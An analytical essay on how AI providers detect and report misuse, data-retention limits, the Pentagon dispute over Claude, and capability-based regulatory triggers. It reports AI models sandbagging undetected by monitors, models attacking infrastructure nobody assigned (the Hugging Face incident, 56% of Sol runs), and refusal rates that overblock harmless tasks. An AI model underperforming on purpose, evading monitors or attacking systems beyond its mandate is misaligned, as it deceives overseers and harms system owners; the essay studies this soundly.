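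A lower standard of evidence can increase both the number of bans and the share that are mistaken. Suppose a provider bans 1,000 accounts when it is 95% sure of each, so about 50 are innocent. It then bans another 1,000 about which it is 60% sure. About 600 of these broke the rules and 400 didn't, so the share of all bans that are mistaken rises from 5% to 22.5%.

The change in practice may be much smaller. Anthropic's reversals suggest that many bans under the old wording were based on suspicion rather than knowledge, so the new text may partly describe what the company was already doing. The policy doesn't specify how strong a suspicion must be. If Anthropic now warns some users it would once have banned, the number of bans could fall. The hub doesn't include a count of warnings, so a reader couldn't tell whether bans fell for this reason or because misuse fell.

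The figures for the second half of 2026 will be especially hard to interpret. Only about seven weeks of that period fall under the new standard, and Anthropic had already expanded its detection systems in August and September. It also began applying new eligibility rules on 12 November. *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that these rules exclude overseas companies controlled from unsupported regions such as China. Some users said they lost their accounts after verifying their identity with a Chinese passport, while others kept theirs. Anthropic could make the next figures more useful by reporting bans before and after 12 November separately and counting location bans on their own.

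### What EU reports add

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online services to publish reports on how they moderate content. Since July 2025, they have had to collect the data for a common template, which requires figures by type of content, EU country and month. Before then, companies used incompatible formats and categories, according to Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules*. Most services report once a year, but platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly EU users report twice.

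OpenAI's report for 2025 covers ChatGPT, its search function, the catalogue of customised chatbots called GPTs, the video generator Sora 1 and a developer forum. According to OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, the company breaks down its moderation actions by type of violation, detection method and restriction applied. Anthropic's ban totals lack these breakdowns.

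OpenAI's counting rules make its enforcement figures harder to use than they appear. If OpenAI removes a violating item and closes the account behind it, it records two actions for one piece of content. It also records warnings as suspensions of service, so the number of suspensions doesn't show how many people lost access. OpenAI lists user reports of content under the violation the user alleges, even if its reviewers find a different one or none.

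Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), the company's first of this kind, covers May to December 2025 and only the parts of Claude.ai that the Act covers. It describes the reporting template as "not always suitable for a service like Claude.ai". The complaint is fair, because the template works best where people post things for others to see, such as videos or product listings. A recruiter who lets a chatbot reject applicants without human review has broken Anthropic's rules, but there is no post to take down, and the chatbot's ranking of applicants looks equally harmless whether or not she reviewed it properly.

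Large platforms' reports are an imperfect model for chatbots. Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025) covers the company's very large platforms and search engine in the first half of 2025, before data collection for the common template began. Maynard's *EU DSA VLOP Dashboard Data* compiles reports for the second half of that year on 30 services, including six Google products, TikTok, X, Facebook and Instagram. Companies' reports now include indicators of precision and recall (also called sensitivity) for their automated detection, neither of which can be calculated from ban totals. A company can estimate precision by rechecking the cases it flagged, but to estimate recall it has to look for violations among the cases it did not flag.

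### What an outsider would need

A report that let outsiders estimate misuse would need four kinds of information:

- the category of each violation, with fraud, hacking, location and payment problems counted separately;
- the number of accounts active in the same period, counted in the same way as the bans;
- the detection route, such as a classifier, a user's complaint or an investigation;
- the results of an independent audit of random samples, both of banned accounts and of accounts the provider left alone.

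Anthropic already has at least some of the first, since it identified 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity. The audit would be the hardest part, but without it the other three cover only the misuse that the provider noticed.

Suppose a chatbot has 200 million active accounts and its provider bans 200,000 of them for fraud. Auditors recheck a sample of the bans and find that 90% were correct, so the provider caught about 180,000 fraudulent accounts. The auditors then examine 50,000 random accounts that the provider didn't ban and find that 25 were used for fraud. At that rate, the provider missed about 100,000 fraudulent accounts. In total, about 280,000 accounts, or 0.14%, were used for fraud, and the provider caught 64% of them. Because the auditors found only 25 such accounts in their sample, the number missed could plausibly be anywhere from 65,000 to 150,000, but that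 range is still far more informative than a count of bans.

The sample has to be large because fraud is rare. If the auditors examined only 1,000 of the accounts left alone, they would probably find no fraud. Examining 50,000 accounts at ten minutes each would take more than 8,000 hours and expose many innocent people's conversations to strangers. Auditors could examine fewer accounts by drawing more of the sample from those a classifier scored as slightly suspicious, then weighting the results to correct for this.

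Auditors would also find accounts they couldn't classify. If they were looking for unauthorised hacking, they might find 25 accounts that clearly belonged to attackers and another 50 whose users could be attackers or hired penetration testers. They should report the uncertain cases separately. The estimate of missed attackers would then range from 100,000 to 300,000, before allowing for sampling error. A larger sample wouldn't narrow that range unless the auditors could find out which users had permission.

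## Uses the developer cannot observe

An audit of randomly chosen accounts works only if somebody has kept the conversations, and often the provider hasn't. A business may ask the provider to store nothing, buy access to the model through a cloud company, or run it on a network that outsiders can't reach. It may also download the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and run its own copy.

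### Who keeps the records

The provider sees more in its own app than anywhere else. On Claude's consumer plans, chats stay in a user's history until the user deletes them, and Anthropic then has up to 30 days to remove them from its servers. If its safety systems flag a chat as a violation, Anthropic keeps the text for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven, according to its *How long do you store my data?*. An investigator could therefore probably still find the recruiter's request about 40 CVs a year later, but could not tell which CVs she opened.

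API records don't last as long. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives 30 days as the normal limit, and OpenAI normally keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days. That may be long enough to catch a burst of fraud, but if a job applicant complains three months after being rejected, the developer will usually have deleted the records. By then, only the employer or the vendor of its recruiting software is likely to have a copy.

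When a cloud company resells a model, which company has the records depends on the service the customer chose. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers Claude through two services. Anthropic's *API and data retention* explains that Anthropic processes the data on Claude Platform on AWS, while AWS processes it on Amazon Bedrock, which sells many developers' models.

AWS also keeps different amounts of Bedrock traffic for different models. It stores all traffic to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days, and its staff may read what a classifier flags, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. For most OpenAI models, it stores only flagged traffic. For Claude Opus 4.8, it stores nothing, according to AWS's *Data retention*. AWS doesn't share this content with the models' developers. But when Fable 5 came out in June 2026, customers could use it on Bedrock only if they let Anthropic keep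 their prompts and outputs for 30 days, as InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported.

Anthropic applies its usage policy to people who reach Claude through a cloud company such as AWS, so some of its rules now cover conversations it can't read. If AWS detects a possible violation, it can ask the customer what the model is for and suspend a customer that doesn't reply, which is more useful than reading the conversations.

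| Arrangement | Records that exist | Who holds them | For how long | Who could establish the functional use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's own app | Full conversations and safety scores | Provider | Until the user deletes them, plus up to 30 days; longer if flagged | The user or her employer |
| Provider's API | Requests and answers, plus the customer's own logs | Provider and customer | Usually 30 days at the provider; the customer sets its own period | The customer |
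| Resale on Amazon Bedrock | All traffic, flagged traffic or none, depending on the model | AWS and customer | Up to 30 days at AWS | The customer, possibly after questions from AWS |
| Closed or classified network | Whatever the customer and its contractors log | Customer and contractors | Customer decides, perhaps in secret | The customer |
| Downloaded weights | Whatever the operator logs, perhaps nothing | Operator | Operator decides | The operator |

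### A fragment of the task

Even complete API logs may not show what a product does. Suppose a vendor's recruiting software sends 40 CVs to a model, one at a time, and asks for each applicant's qualifications and years of experience. The vendor's own code turns the answers into scores, and another company's model writes 35 rejection letters. The first provider's logs contain requests to extract facts from text and the second's contain the letters, but neither set of logs contains the scores. The vendor could explain the product in its instructions to the first model, but it doesn't have to, because the model can list qualifications without being told they will be used for hiring.

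Attackers also benefit from dividing work across agents or conversations. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an operation against about 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. An OpenAI executive gave reporters a simpler example, in which someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one (*OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, Axios, 2026).

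### Contracts to keep nothing

Under a zero data retention contract, the provider does not store prompts or answers after it replies. Classifiers still check each request. Anthropic keeps the classifier results even for these customers, and it may keep flagged content for up to two years. For requests that are not flagged, it has only a score, without the text that would explain it. OpenAI approves customers for zero retention individually and makes them responsible for ensuring that their users follow its policies.

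On 9 June 2026 Anthropic began requiring 30-day data retention for its most capable models, including for customers with zero-retention contracts. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* justifies this with attacks that are visible only across many requests. In one, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one gets through, and this pattern can't be detected without a record of earlier attempts.

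Anthropic expected its data retention requirement to be unpopular, and it was. According to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, banks, healthcare providers and law firms couldn't adopt the models because storing proprietary data would break privacy frameworks and EU data protection law. Whether EU law forbids such storage depends on the data and the contract, but a bank's lawyers may not want to take the risk.

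Both companies have since developed systems in which the customer can hold the logs and software searches them for patterns. With OpenAI's system, the company learns only the category and severity of an alert, according to its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Anthropic's system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, entered public beta in November. It searches a rolling window of traffic for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and for signs of stolen credentials. The alerts go to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to review them, according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*.

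Warning the customer helps a bank whose access key has been stolen, or whose AI agent has broken into a database that nobody asked it to touch, because the bank wants to know. It also helps a dishonest customer by revealing that the monitor has noticed something. OpenAI can at least act on the category it receives. Neither system seems likely to catch an employer that lets a model reject applicants without human review, since that looks nothing like an attack.

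### The Pentagon and Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic signed a contract worth up to $200 million with the Pentagon in summer 2025, and Claude was the first model on the Pentagon's classified networks. By February 2026 the two were openly disputing how the military could use it. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI to permit "all lawful purposes", according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. A senior official complained that both categories had considerable grey areas, and argued that it was unworkable to negotiate individual uses with a supplier or have Claude unexpectedly block some of them.

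The two sides also disagreed about whether Anthropic had tried to find out how the military was using its model. The military had used Claude in the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir, a company that sells data analysis software to armed forces. According to the official, an Anthropic executive asked a Palantir executive whether the raid had involved Claude, in a way that implied disapproval. If so, Anthropic had to ask a business partner how its own model had been used. Anthropic flatly denied the official's account, saying it had not discussed Claude's use in specific operations with the Pentagon, or with industry partners outside routine technical conversations.

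On 26 February Anthropic refused to allow unrestricted military use of its AI, although military officials had threatened to use Cold War-era legislation to force it. *AI firm Anthropic rejects unrestricted US military use* (Ford, 2026) reports that a Pentagon spokesman denied any interest in either of the two uses. In a statement published by Anthropic, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said that the two uses had never been part of its contracts. BGR's *Anthropic Rejected The Pentagon's Surveillance Push* reports that in March the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, the first designation of its kind, and that Anthropic began a legal challenge.

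If the Pentagon wanted neither of the uses Anthropic sought to restrict, the dispute was mostly about who would decide what counted as such a use. Anthropic had good reason to want the limits in writing, but it would depend on the customer to report a breach on a network it couldn't see. Claude's refusals don't depend on such reports, because they work wherever the model runs. However, Claude can act only on what it receives. If asked to find links between 10,000 phone numbers, it may not be able to tell whether the phones belong to Americans.

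### Claude in Maven and the strike on Minab

The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) reports that US forces hit 1,000 targets on 28 February, the first day of the war with Iran, with the help of an AI platform that included Claude. The platform was Maven, which Palantir built for the Pentagon. On the same day, a missile hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab and killed an estimated 120 children. The New Republic's opinion piece *Claude Is Guilt-Ridden About the War* puts the toll at more than 150 children and adults and also says that the Palantir-built platform included Claude.

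Claude's presence in Maven doesn't establish that it had any part in choosing the school. It might have summarised intelligence about the site, ranked it among other targets, or had no involvement with it. Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic’s battle with the Pentagon* describes a New York Times report, citing officials, that outdated targeting data may have led to the strike. That is compatible with all three possibilities, since outdated data can lead to the same mistake whether or not a model is used.

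Amodei said in June that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played. He still said the use hadn't crossed the company's red lines, because "a human made that final call, not Claude", as Amnesty International USA quotes him. The two statements are consistent if the red line is full autonomy, since a strike decided on by a human doesn't cross that line, whatever the model did beforehand. But Anthropic still needs someone else to confirm that a person decided. Even a confirmed human decision doesn't show how much the model's output shaped it, because the officer may have had hours to check the target or only seconds.

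Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). That leaves open whether the software had a role. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). By then, the Senate Armed Services Committee had tried to force their release with a version of the annual defence bill that would limit the defence secretary's travel funds until he complied.

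Maven's logs could establish Claude's role if they record where the target came from, what Claude received and wrote about it, and what the approving officer saw. The Pentagon and perhaps Palantir would hold these logs. Anthropic could help interpret them, but it apparently has none of its own.

Anthropic's published policy doesn't show which military uses the company had permitted. The current text forbids using Claude for battlefield management or for software that targets weapons, which seems to rule out much of what Maven does. But another clause lets Anthropic's contracts with certain governments "tailor use restrictions to that customer's public mission and legal authorities" if Anthropic judges that the contractual restrictions and the safeguards are adequate. An outsider would need the contract to know what the military may do, and the military's logs to know whether it kept to the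 terms.

### Weights that anyone can download

A developer that publishes a model's weights can set licence conditions, but it has no user accounts to close and receives no traffic that it could classify. It may have removed some dangerous capabilities before release, but this does not stop people from using the model to rank CVs, which requires only ordinary capabilities.

A cloud company that hosts an open-weight model can keep logs, but it may choose not to. AWS exempts gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, two of OpenAI's open-weight models, from the retention it applies to OpenAI's closed models. If a firm runs the model on its own servers, the only records are those the firm decides to make.

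The evidence on adoption is weak for the same reason. Meta announced in March 2025 that its open-weight Llama models had passed a billion downloads, which at least shows that open weights are not a niche interest. But downloads don't show how many people use the models, since one copy can serve a company of 50,000 people, while an automated testing system may download the same file every night without putting it to practical use. Even an exact count of copies would not show what people use them for.

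Being unable to observe open-weight use matters more for some harms than for others. A labour inspector investigating a single employer loses fairly little, because the employer always had the best evidence of how it chose its staff. Investigators of a fraud ring lose more, because a provider can notice 200 accounts sending nearly identical requests. If the ring runs 200 private copies of a model instead, there is no common record, and investigators have to start from the victims.

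### Privacy, and what customers could report

If providers kept records of all use, the people with the most to lose would often be those who did not choose to use the model. To check how a recruiter treats 40 applicants, the provider would have to store their CVs, which none of them agreed to give it. Hospitals and law firms hold even more sensitive material. Anthropic's customers told it that strict rules govern who may see privileged legal documents, non-public information and drug-safety reports, and that only their own staff could therefore review flagged material. A military has an even stronger objection, because foreign intelligence services would target a supplier that could follow its operations live.

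Anthropic tries to reduce the risk when it retains data from its most capable models. Only a small group of approved reviewers can read a conversation, typically after an automated flag, and a log they can't alter records each access. These controls protect better against curious employees than against a court order, and they do less for a customer that is legally forbidden to share the data at all.

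Logging by the customer avoids much of this problem and can produce better evidence. Anthropic offers business customers an activity feed that goes back six years, and by default it stores transcripts from its desktop and coding tools for as long. An employer could match such records with its hiring system to see which CVs the recruiter opened after reading the chatbot's summary. That would come close to establishing functional use, which the provider can't do from the chat alone. But the employer may never look, or may choose to keep the logs only briefly because it expects to be sued. A legal duty to keep them for as long as an applicant can bring a claim would deal with the second problem.

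A provider could also write a right of audit into its contracts. AWS's power to question customers is a limited version of this, and it relies on honest answers. The Pentagon dispute suggests that such a right may be hard to use with a powerful customer. By the official's account, a single question about one raid caused offence, and a supplier that wants to keep a $200 million contract may decide not to ask another. An independent inspector with security clearance would be better placed to investigate than the supplier, because the inspector's income wouldn't depend on the answer.

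Aggregate reports disclose less than raw logs. Clio, Anthropic's system for grouping conversations, produces them for research, with minimum group sizes to protect individuals. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* says the company also runs a separate version for safety work, whose results a few authorised staff can link to accounts. A customer could run a similar tool on its own logs and publish only the totals, such as how many applicants a model ranked and how many of those a person then read about in full. A defence ministry could give a legislature the number of targets for which a model had summarised the intelligence, and the median time an officer spent on each before approving it. Such figures might have shown whether human review in Maven was more than a formality, but establishing what happened at Minab would require the logs for that target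 and someone with the authority to demand them.

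## Whether capability-based triggers avoid the problem

A developer that can't see how people use its model on a classified network or a private server can still test the model before releasing it. Some laws and company policies therefore use capability-based triggers, which depend on what a model can do and not on what people do with it. The argument for them is short:

1. Developers can measure what a model can do before release, without knowing who will use it.
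2. The gravest harms from AI, such as an engineered pandemic or an attack on a power grid, depend on capabilities that few models have.
3. Rules should therefore attach to capability.

A capability-based trigger can identify the models that need attention, but the developer then has to act on them. If the developer's duty is to help defenders and refuse attackers, it still has to work out what each person wants the model for.

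### Compute, test results and revenue

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic on decimal numbers). The provider must then assess and reduce systemic risks, which according to the European Commission include risks to fundamental rights and safety, and loss of control over the model.

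A common rule of thumb is that training a model takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each fragment of text it trains on. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion fragments needs 6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13 operations, or just over 10^25. A developer can calculate this before training starts.

Company safety frameworks rely on tests instead. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets "High" and "Critical" thresholds in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to speed up AI research. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them even during development. In August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company is rewriting the framework because its models are approaching or reaching the top thresholds.

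New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also uses the developer's size as a trigger. Frontier model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. California's similar law, in force since January 2026, combines the same revenue figure with a compute threshold of 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's.

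Revenue is easy to audit, and a company knows in advance whether the law covers it. But revenue measures commercial success, which is only loosely related to danger. A start-up that has raised billions from investors and sold almost nothing could train a very capable model and stay below $500 million in revenue.

### How closely compute tracks ability

Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable, so the EU's threshold is a sensible first guess at capability. More efficient training methods weaken the connection. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, matching a model trained with 10^25 operations would take only 2.5 × 10^24 two years later, well under the threshold. OpenAI's framework says that advances in reasoning can produce new capabilities with less training than before. The threshold also leaves out the compute used to run a finished model,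 even though a model can often do more if it has hours to work on a problem.

The triggers can also miss later training by someone else. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model that took 3 × 10^25 operations, that means more than 10^25 operations of further training. If the company can't find out the original figure, it can use a third of the legal threshold instead. For models with systemic risk, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives this as a third of 10^25 operations.

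The one-third compute threshold spares thousands of firms that adapt a model to answer customers' questions. But someone could train an open-weight model to stop refusing requests, or train it further in hacking, with a tiny fraction of that compute. The Commission may still be able to act below the threshold. Technology's Legal Edge, a law-firm blog, describes the Commission's test as a case-by-case judgment about whether the model has changed significantly, with the one-third figure creating only a presumption.

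The compute threshold can also cover too many models. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that the threshold dated from 2023 and that tens of models would probably exceed it within months. The Commission can change the threshold, and experts and EU governments had urged it to, but it had not committed to doing so.

Raising the number would not settle which models are dangerous. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. Technology's Legal Edge considers this standard deliberately broad because lawmakers expect it to evolve. But a model doesn't always become less dangerous when better ones come out. A model that can break into a small company's network in April can still do so in December. Defenders may have improved by then, but small companies are often slow to patch their systems.

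The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. The criteria in Annex XIII of the Act include the model's number of business customers and end users, so reach still matters, but they don't cover what those users do with the model.

### Imagined users

Testing a model's abilities directly avoids the weaknesses of compute, but the thresholds still depend on what particular kinds of users could do with the model. OpenAI's High threshold for biology applies if a model gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance", compared with the tools available in 2021, to novices trying to make a known biological or chemical threat. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. The Critical threshold can apply if a model would enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat.

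An evaluator therefore has to decide what a novice knows, what else he could look up and how long he would persist. This is reasonable, since safe makers also have to assume a burglar with certain tools and a certain amount of time. But it qualifies the first premise, because the evaluator needs a good idea of who the users might be, even without knowing who they actually are. If the test assumes a lone novice and the real danger is a small group that includes one trained biologist, the result may be misleading.

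The second premise is true of some grave harms and false of others. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and EU requirements, covers harmful manipulation as well as cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. It concludes that monitoring after release is often a better way to deal with influence operations than testing a model beforehand. Writing one persuasive post about an election is an ordinary ability, and the post becomes part of an influence operation when the same people run 5,000 accounts that appear to belong to unrelated people.

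The framework's definition of systemic risk includes a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths in one incident. A model that merely summarised out-of-date intelligence could contribute to an air strike that killed more people than that, and no test of rare capabilities would reveal this risk.

### Drawing out what a model can do

A test result depends on the tools, instructions and number of attempts that the evaluator gives the model. If a model succeeds at a particular attack in 5% of attempts, an evaluator who tries ten times has about a 40% chance of seeing it succeed at least once (1 − 0.95^10). A criminal who tries 100 times has a chance of more than 99%. OpenAI therefore treats a one-off test as a lower bound on what people may get from the model after release.

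Models can also perform below their ability. They increasingly suspect that they are being tested, which matters if they behave differently in tests. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls deliberate underperformance "sandbagging" and tells evaluators to overcome it or assume a conservatively high result. The concern is realistic, since OpenAI found that when testers pushed GPT-6 Astra to underperform, it could do so without its monitors noticing.

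One response is to act before the evidence is complete. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, and it strengthened its precautions for that reason. This approach makes a missed danger less likely, but it leaves a company that wants to sell the model to decide how much doubt is enough to trigger precautions.

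### GPT-6 Astra and the "Critical" rating

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) on 1 September that Astra met the threshold. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers during training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 more recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs web code in the Chrome browser. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unreported flaws. In separate sessions led by experts, it built an attack that broke out of a hardened browser and took control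 of the computer when someone opened a file. It also found a way to get from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system.

An outside evaluator's results were less clear-cut. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared the model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones, but neither model solved any challenge at the top level, "Elite". These results don't refute OpenAI, because a model needs to meet only one of the two conditions. But two careful evaluators could disagree about whether the same results show that Astra can attack "many" hardened systems, because the framework doesn't define "many".

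Evidence on the other condition came in December from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on its hardest cyber range, a simulated company network for practising attacks. In the institute's earlier ranges, staff had planted a weak path for models to find, but Zero Energy has none. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), the institute spent five months designing, building and securing the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

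| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen on its ranges before. The institute concluded that the results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models.

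Twelve successes in 12 runs are strong evidence of a high success rate on this network. If the true rate were 78%, 12 straight successes would happen only about one time in 20, so the rate is probably higher. The runs show less about other networks, because all 12 targeted the same one. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that a setup error gave the model a head start and that no security team was watching. A real company might have noticed an intruder during 15 hours of experiments. The institute had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the test measured what the models could do, not what an ordinary customer could get them to do.

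This is about the best evidence there is for the first premise. The institute measured a dangerous ability without knowing anything about OpenAI's customers, and it tested GPT-6.2 Astra before release.

### Attackers and defenders again

Some of what OpenAI did in response didn't depend on users' purposes either. It isolated its training systems more strictly, encrypted saved copies of the model and monitored the model's own actions. These measures protect against theft and against a model attacking systems nobody told it to attack, as OpenAI's earlier models had done to Hugging Face. In a test based on that incident, GPT-5.6 Sol targeted the surrounding security infrastructure in 56% of runs without production safeguards, while Astra never did.

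A capability-based trigger works well for this danger because there may be no malicious user whose purpose needs discovering. It works best inside the developer's laboratory, where the developer knows what it has authorised. After release, the monitor has to judge whether a customer's AI agent is exceeding its instructions or testing a network with the owner's permission.

To limit misuse, OpenAI had to decide whom to help. It restricted Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers, planned to widen access for defenders later, and trained the model to refuse more often. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent,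 but the calculation shows why OpenAI needs the classifiers and account reviews it has behind the refusals.

OpenAI warned that its checks might pause or end harmless tasks, including some with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. It also acknowledged that limits on Astra would prevent some agencies and businesses from fixing weaknesses in their own systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Verification programmes reduce this harm by collecting evidence about the person asking, but that brings back the problem of establishing whether a network's owner has agreed to a test.

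The Critical rating did help OpenAI decide which kinds of requests to examine. A company can't investigate the purpose of every request, and it can reasonably spend far more effort on requests to break into hardened networks than on requests to summarise CVs.

### Taking the ability out

A developer could avoid judging users by making the model unable to do dangerous tasks for anyone. This is especially attractive for open-weight models, whose developers can't police use after release. Training a model to refuse such tasks is a weak substitute for removing the ability. NIST, the US standards agency, reported that when US and UK government testers tried Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks.

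For the next version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data and from the practice tasks used in later training, as InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026) describes. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
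|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model kept about five-sixths of the improvement over Kimi K3. Much of the remaining skill probably comes from general programming ability, since someone who understands how software works can often see how to break it. Moonshot could have cut deeper, but perhaps only by making the model worse at the coding most people want it for.

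Moonshot said it only wanted to avoid releasing open weights that could do more in cyberattacks than existing open models. By its own figures it succeeded, because DeepSeek's model already scored higher. Removing hacking skills from a model also affects every private copy. However, someone with the weights could train the skills back in, and defenders lose them too.

Open models also limit how long restrictions on closed ones can help. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) quotes the AI Security Institute's finding that two recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months. If the same four-to-seven-month gap applied to GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, an open model with similar cyber skills would appear between January and April 2027. The gap may well be longer, because the institute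 cautions that its finding doesn't predict whether open models will match the most recent jumps in ability.

### Ordinary abilities in hiring and credit

When a recruiter lets a chatbot choose five applicants out of 40, the chatbot has to read and rank CVs, which models far below any frontier threshold can easily do. Any harm would come from how the recruiter uses the ranking in making the decision.

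A bank could predict which borrowers will default with a simple statistical model that uses 50 inputs, such as income and past missed payments. Fitting it to a million old loans in 100 passes would take roughly 3 × 10^10 operations by the same rule of thumb as before, about 330 trillion times fewer than the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A bank using this model could still turn down people from one neighbourhood far more often than equally reliable borrowers from another. The AI Act therefore lists assessing people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use, whatever the size of the model.

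Lowering the capability threshold wouldn't help. A threshold low enough to include the bank's model would also include spam filters and weather forecasts, and regulators would still have to find out which of these systems are used to decide who gets a loan.

OpenAI's framework excludes such harms by design. The company tracks a capability only if it could plausibly lead to severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely hurt, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The harm must also be new, meaning that people couldn't have caused it in the same way with the tools of 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Unfair hiring can affect a great many people without meeting these criteria, because it is much older than AI and builds up through thousands of separate decisions, many of which a court could put right.

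A more capable model can indirectly gain more influence over who gets an interview, because a recruiter may check an unreliable chatbot's ranking carefully but stop checking one that is usually right. A capability test wouldn't detect this change, since it happens in the recruiter's habits. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra extensively for its ability to attack browsers, but an employer could use it to rank applicants without anyone having tested how its rankings change with the name on a CV.

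### Regulating models or uses

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, make a strong case against relying on rules for models. A model has no way to distinguish a marketer's request for a persuasive email from a fraudster's, so safety training can't make it help only the marketer. They would put defences where the context is visible, for example in email services that scan for suspicious links. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made a related objection when he vetoed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. He complained that it would apply strict standards to even the basic functions of large models without considering whether a system was used in a high-risk setting.

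*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) argues for acting earlier on the grounds that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model once it is in use, and that capabilities can spread quickly through open release, copying or theft. If so, a regulator that waits to see how people use a model may be unable to undo the damage. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends compute as a first filter for choosing which models to test more closely, because it is measurable before training, hard to disguise and relevant to only a few companies. The paper opposes using compute alone to decide which safeguards a model needs, and this is a good answer to much of the criticism of the 10^25 threshold.

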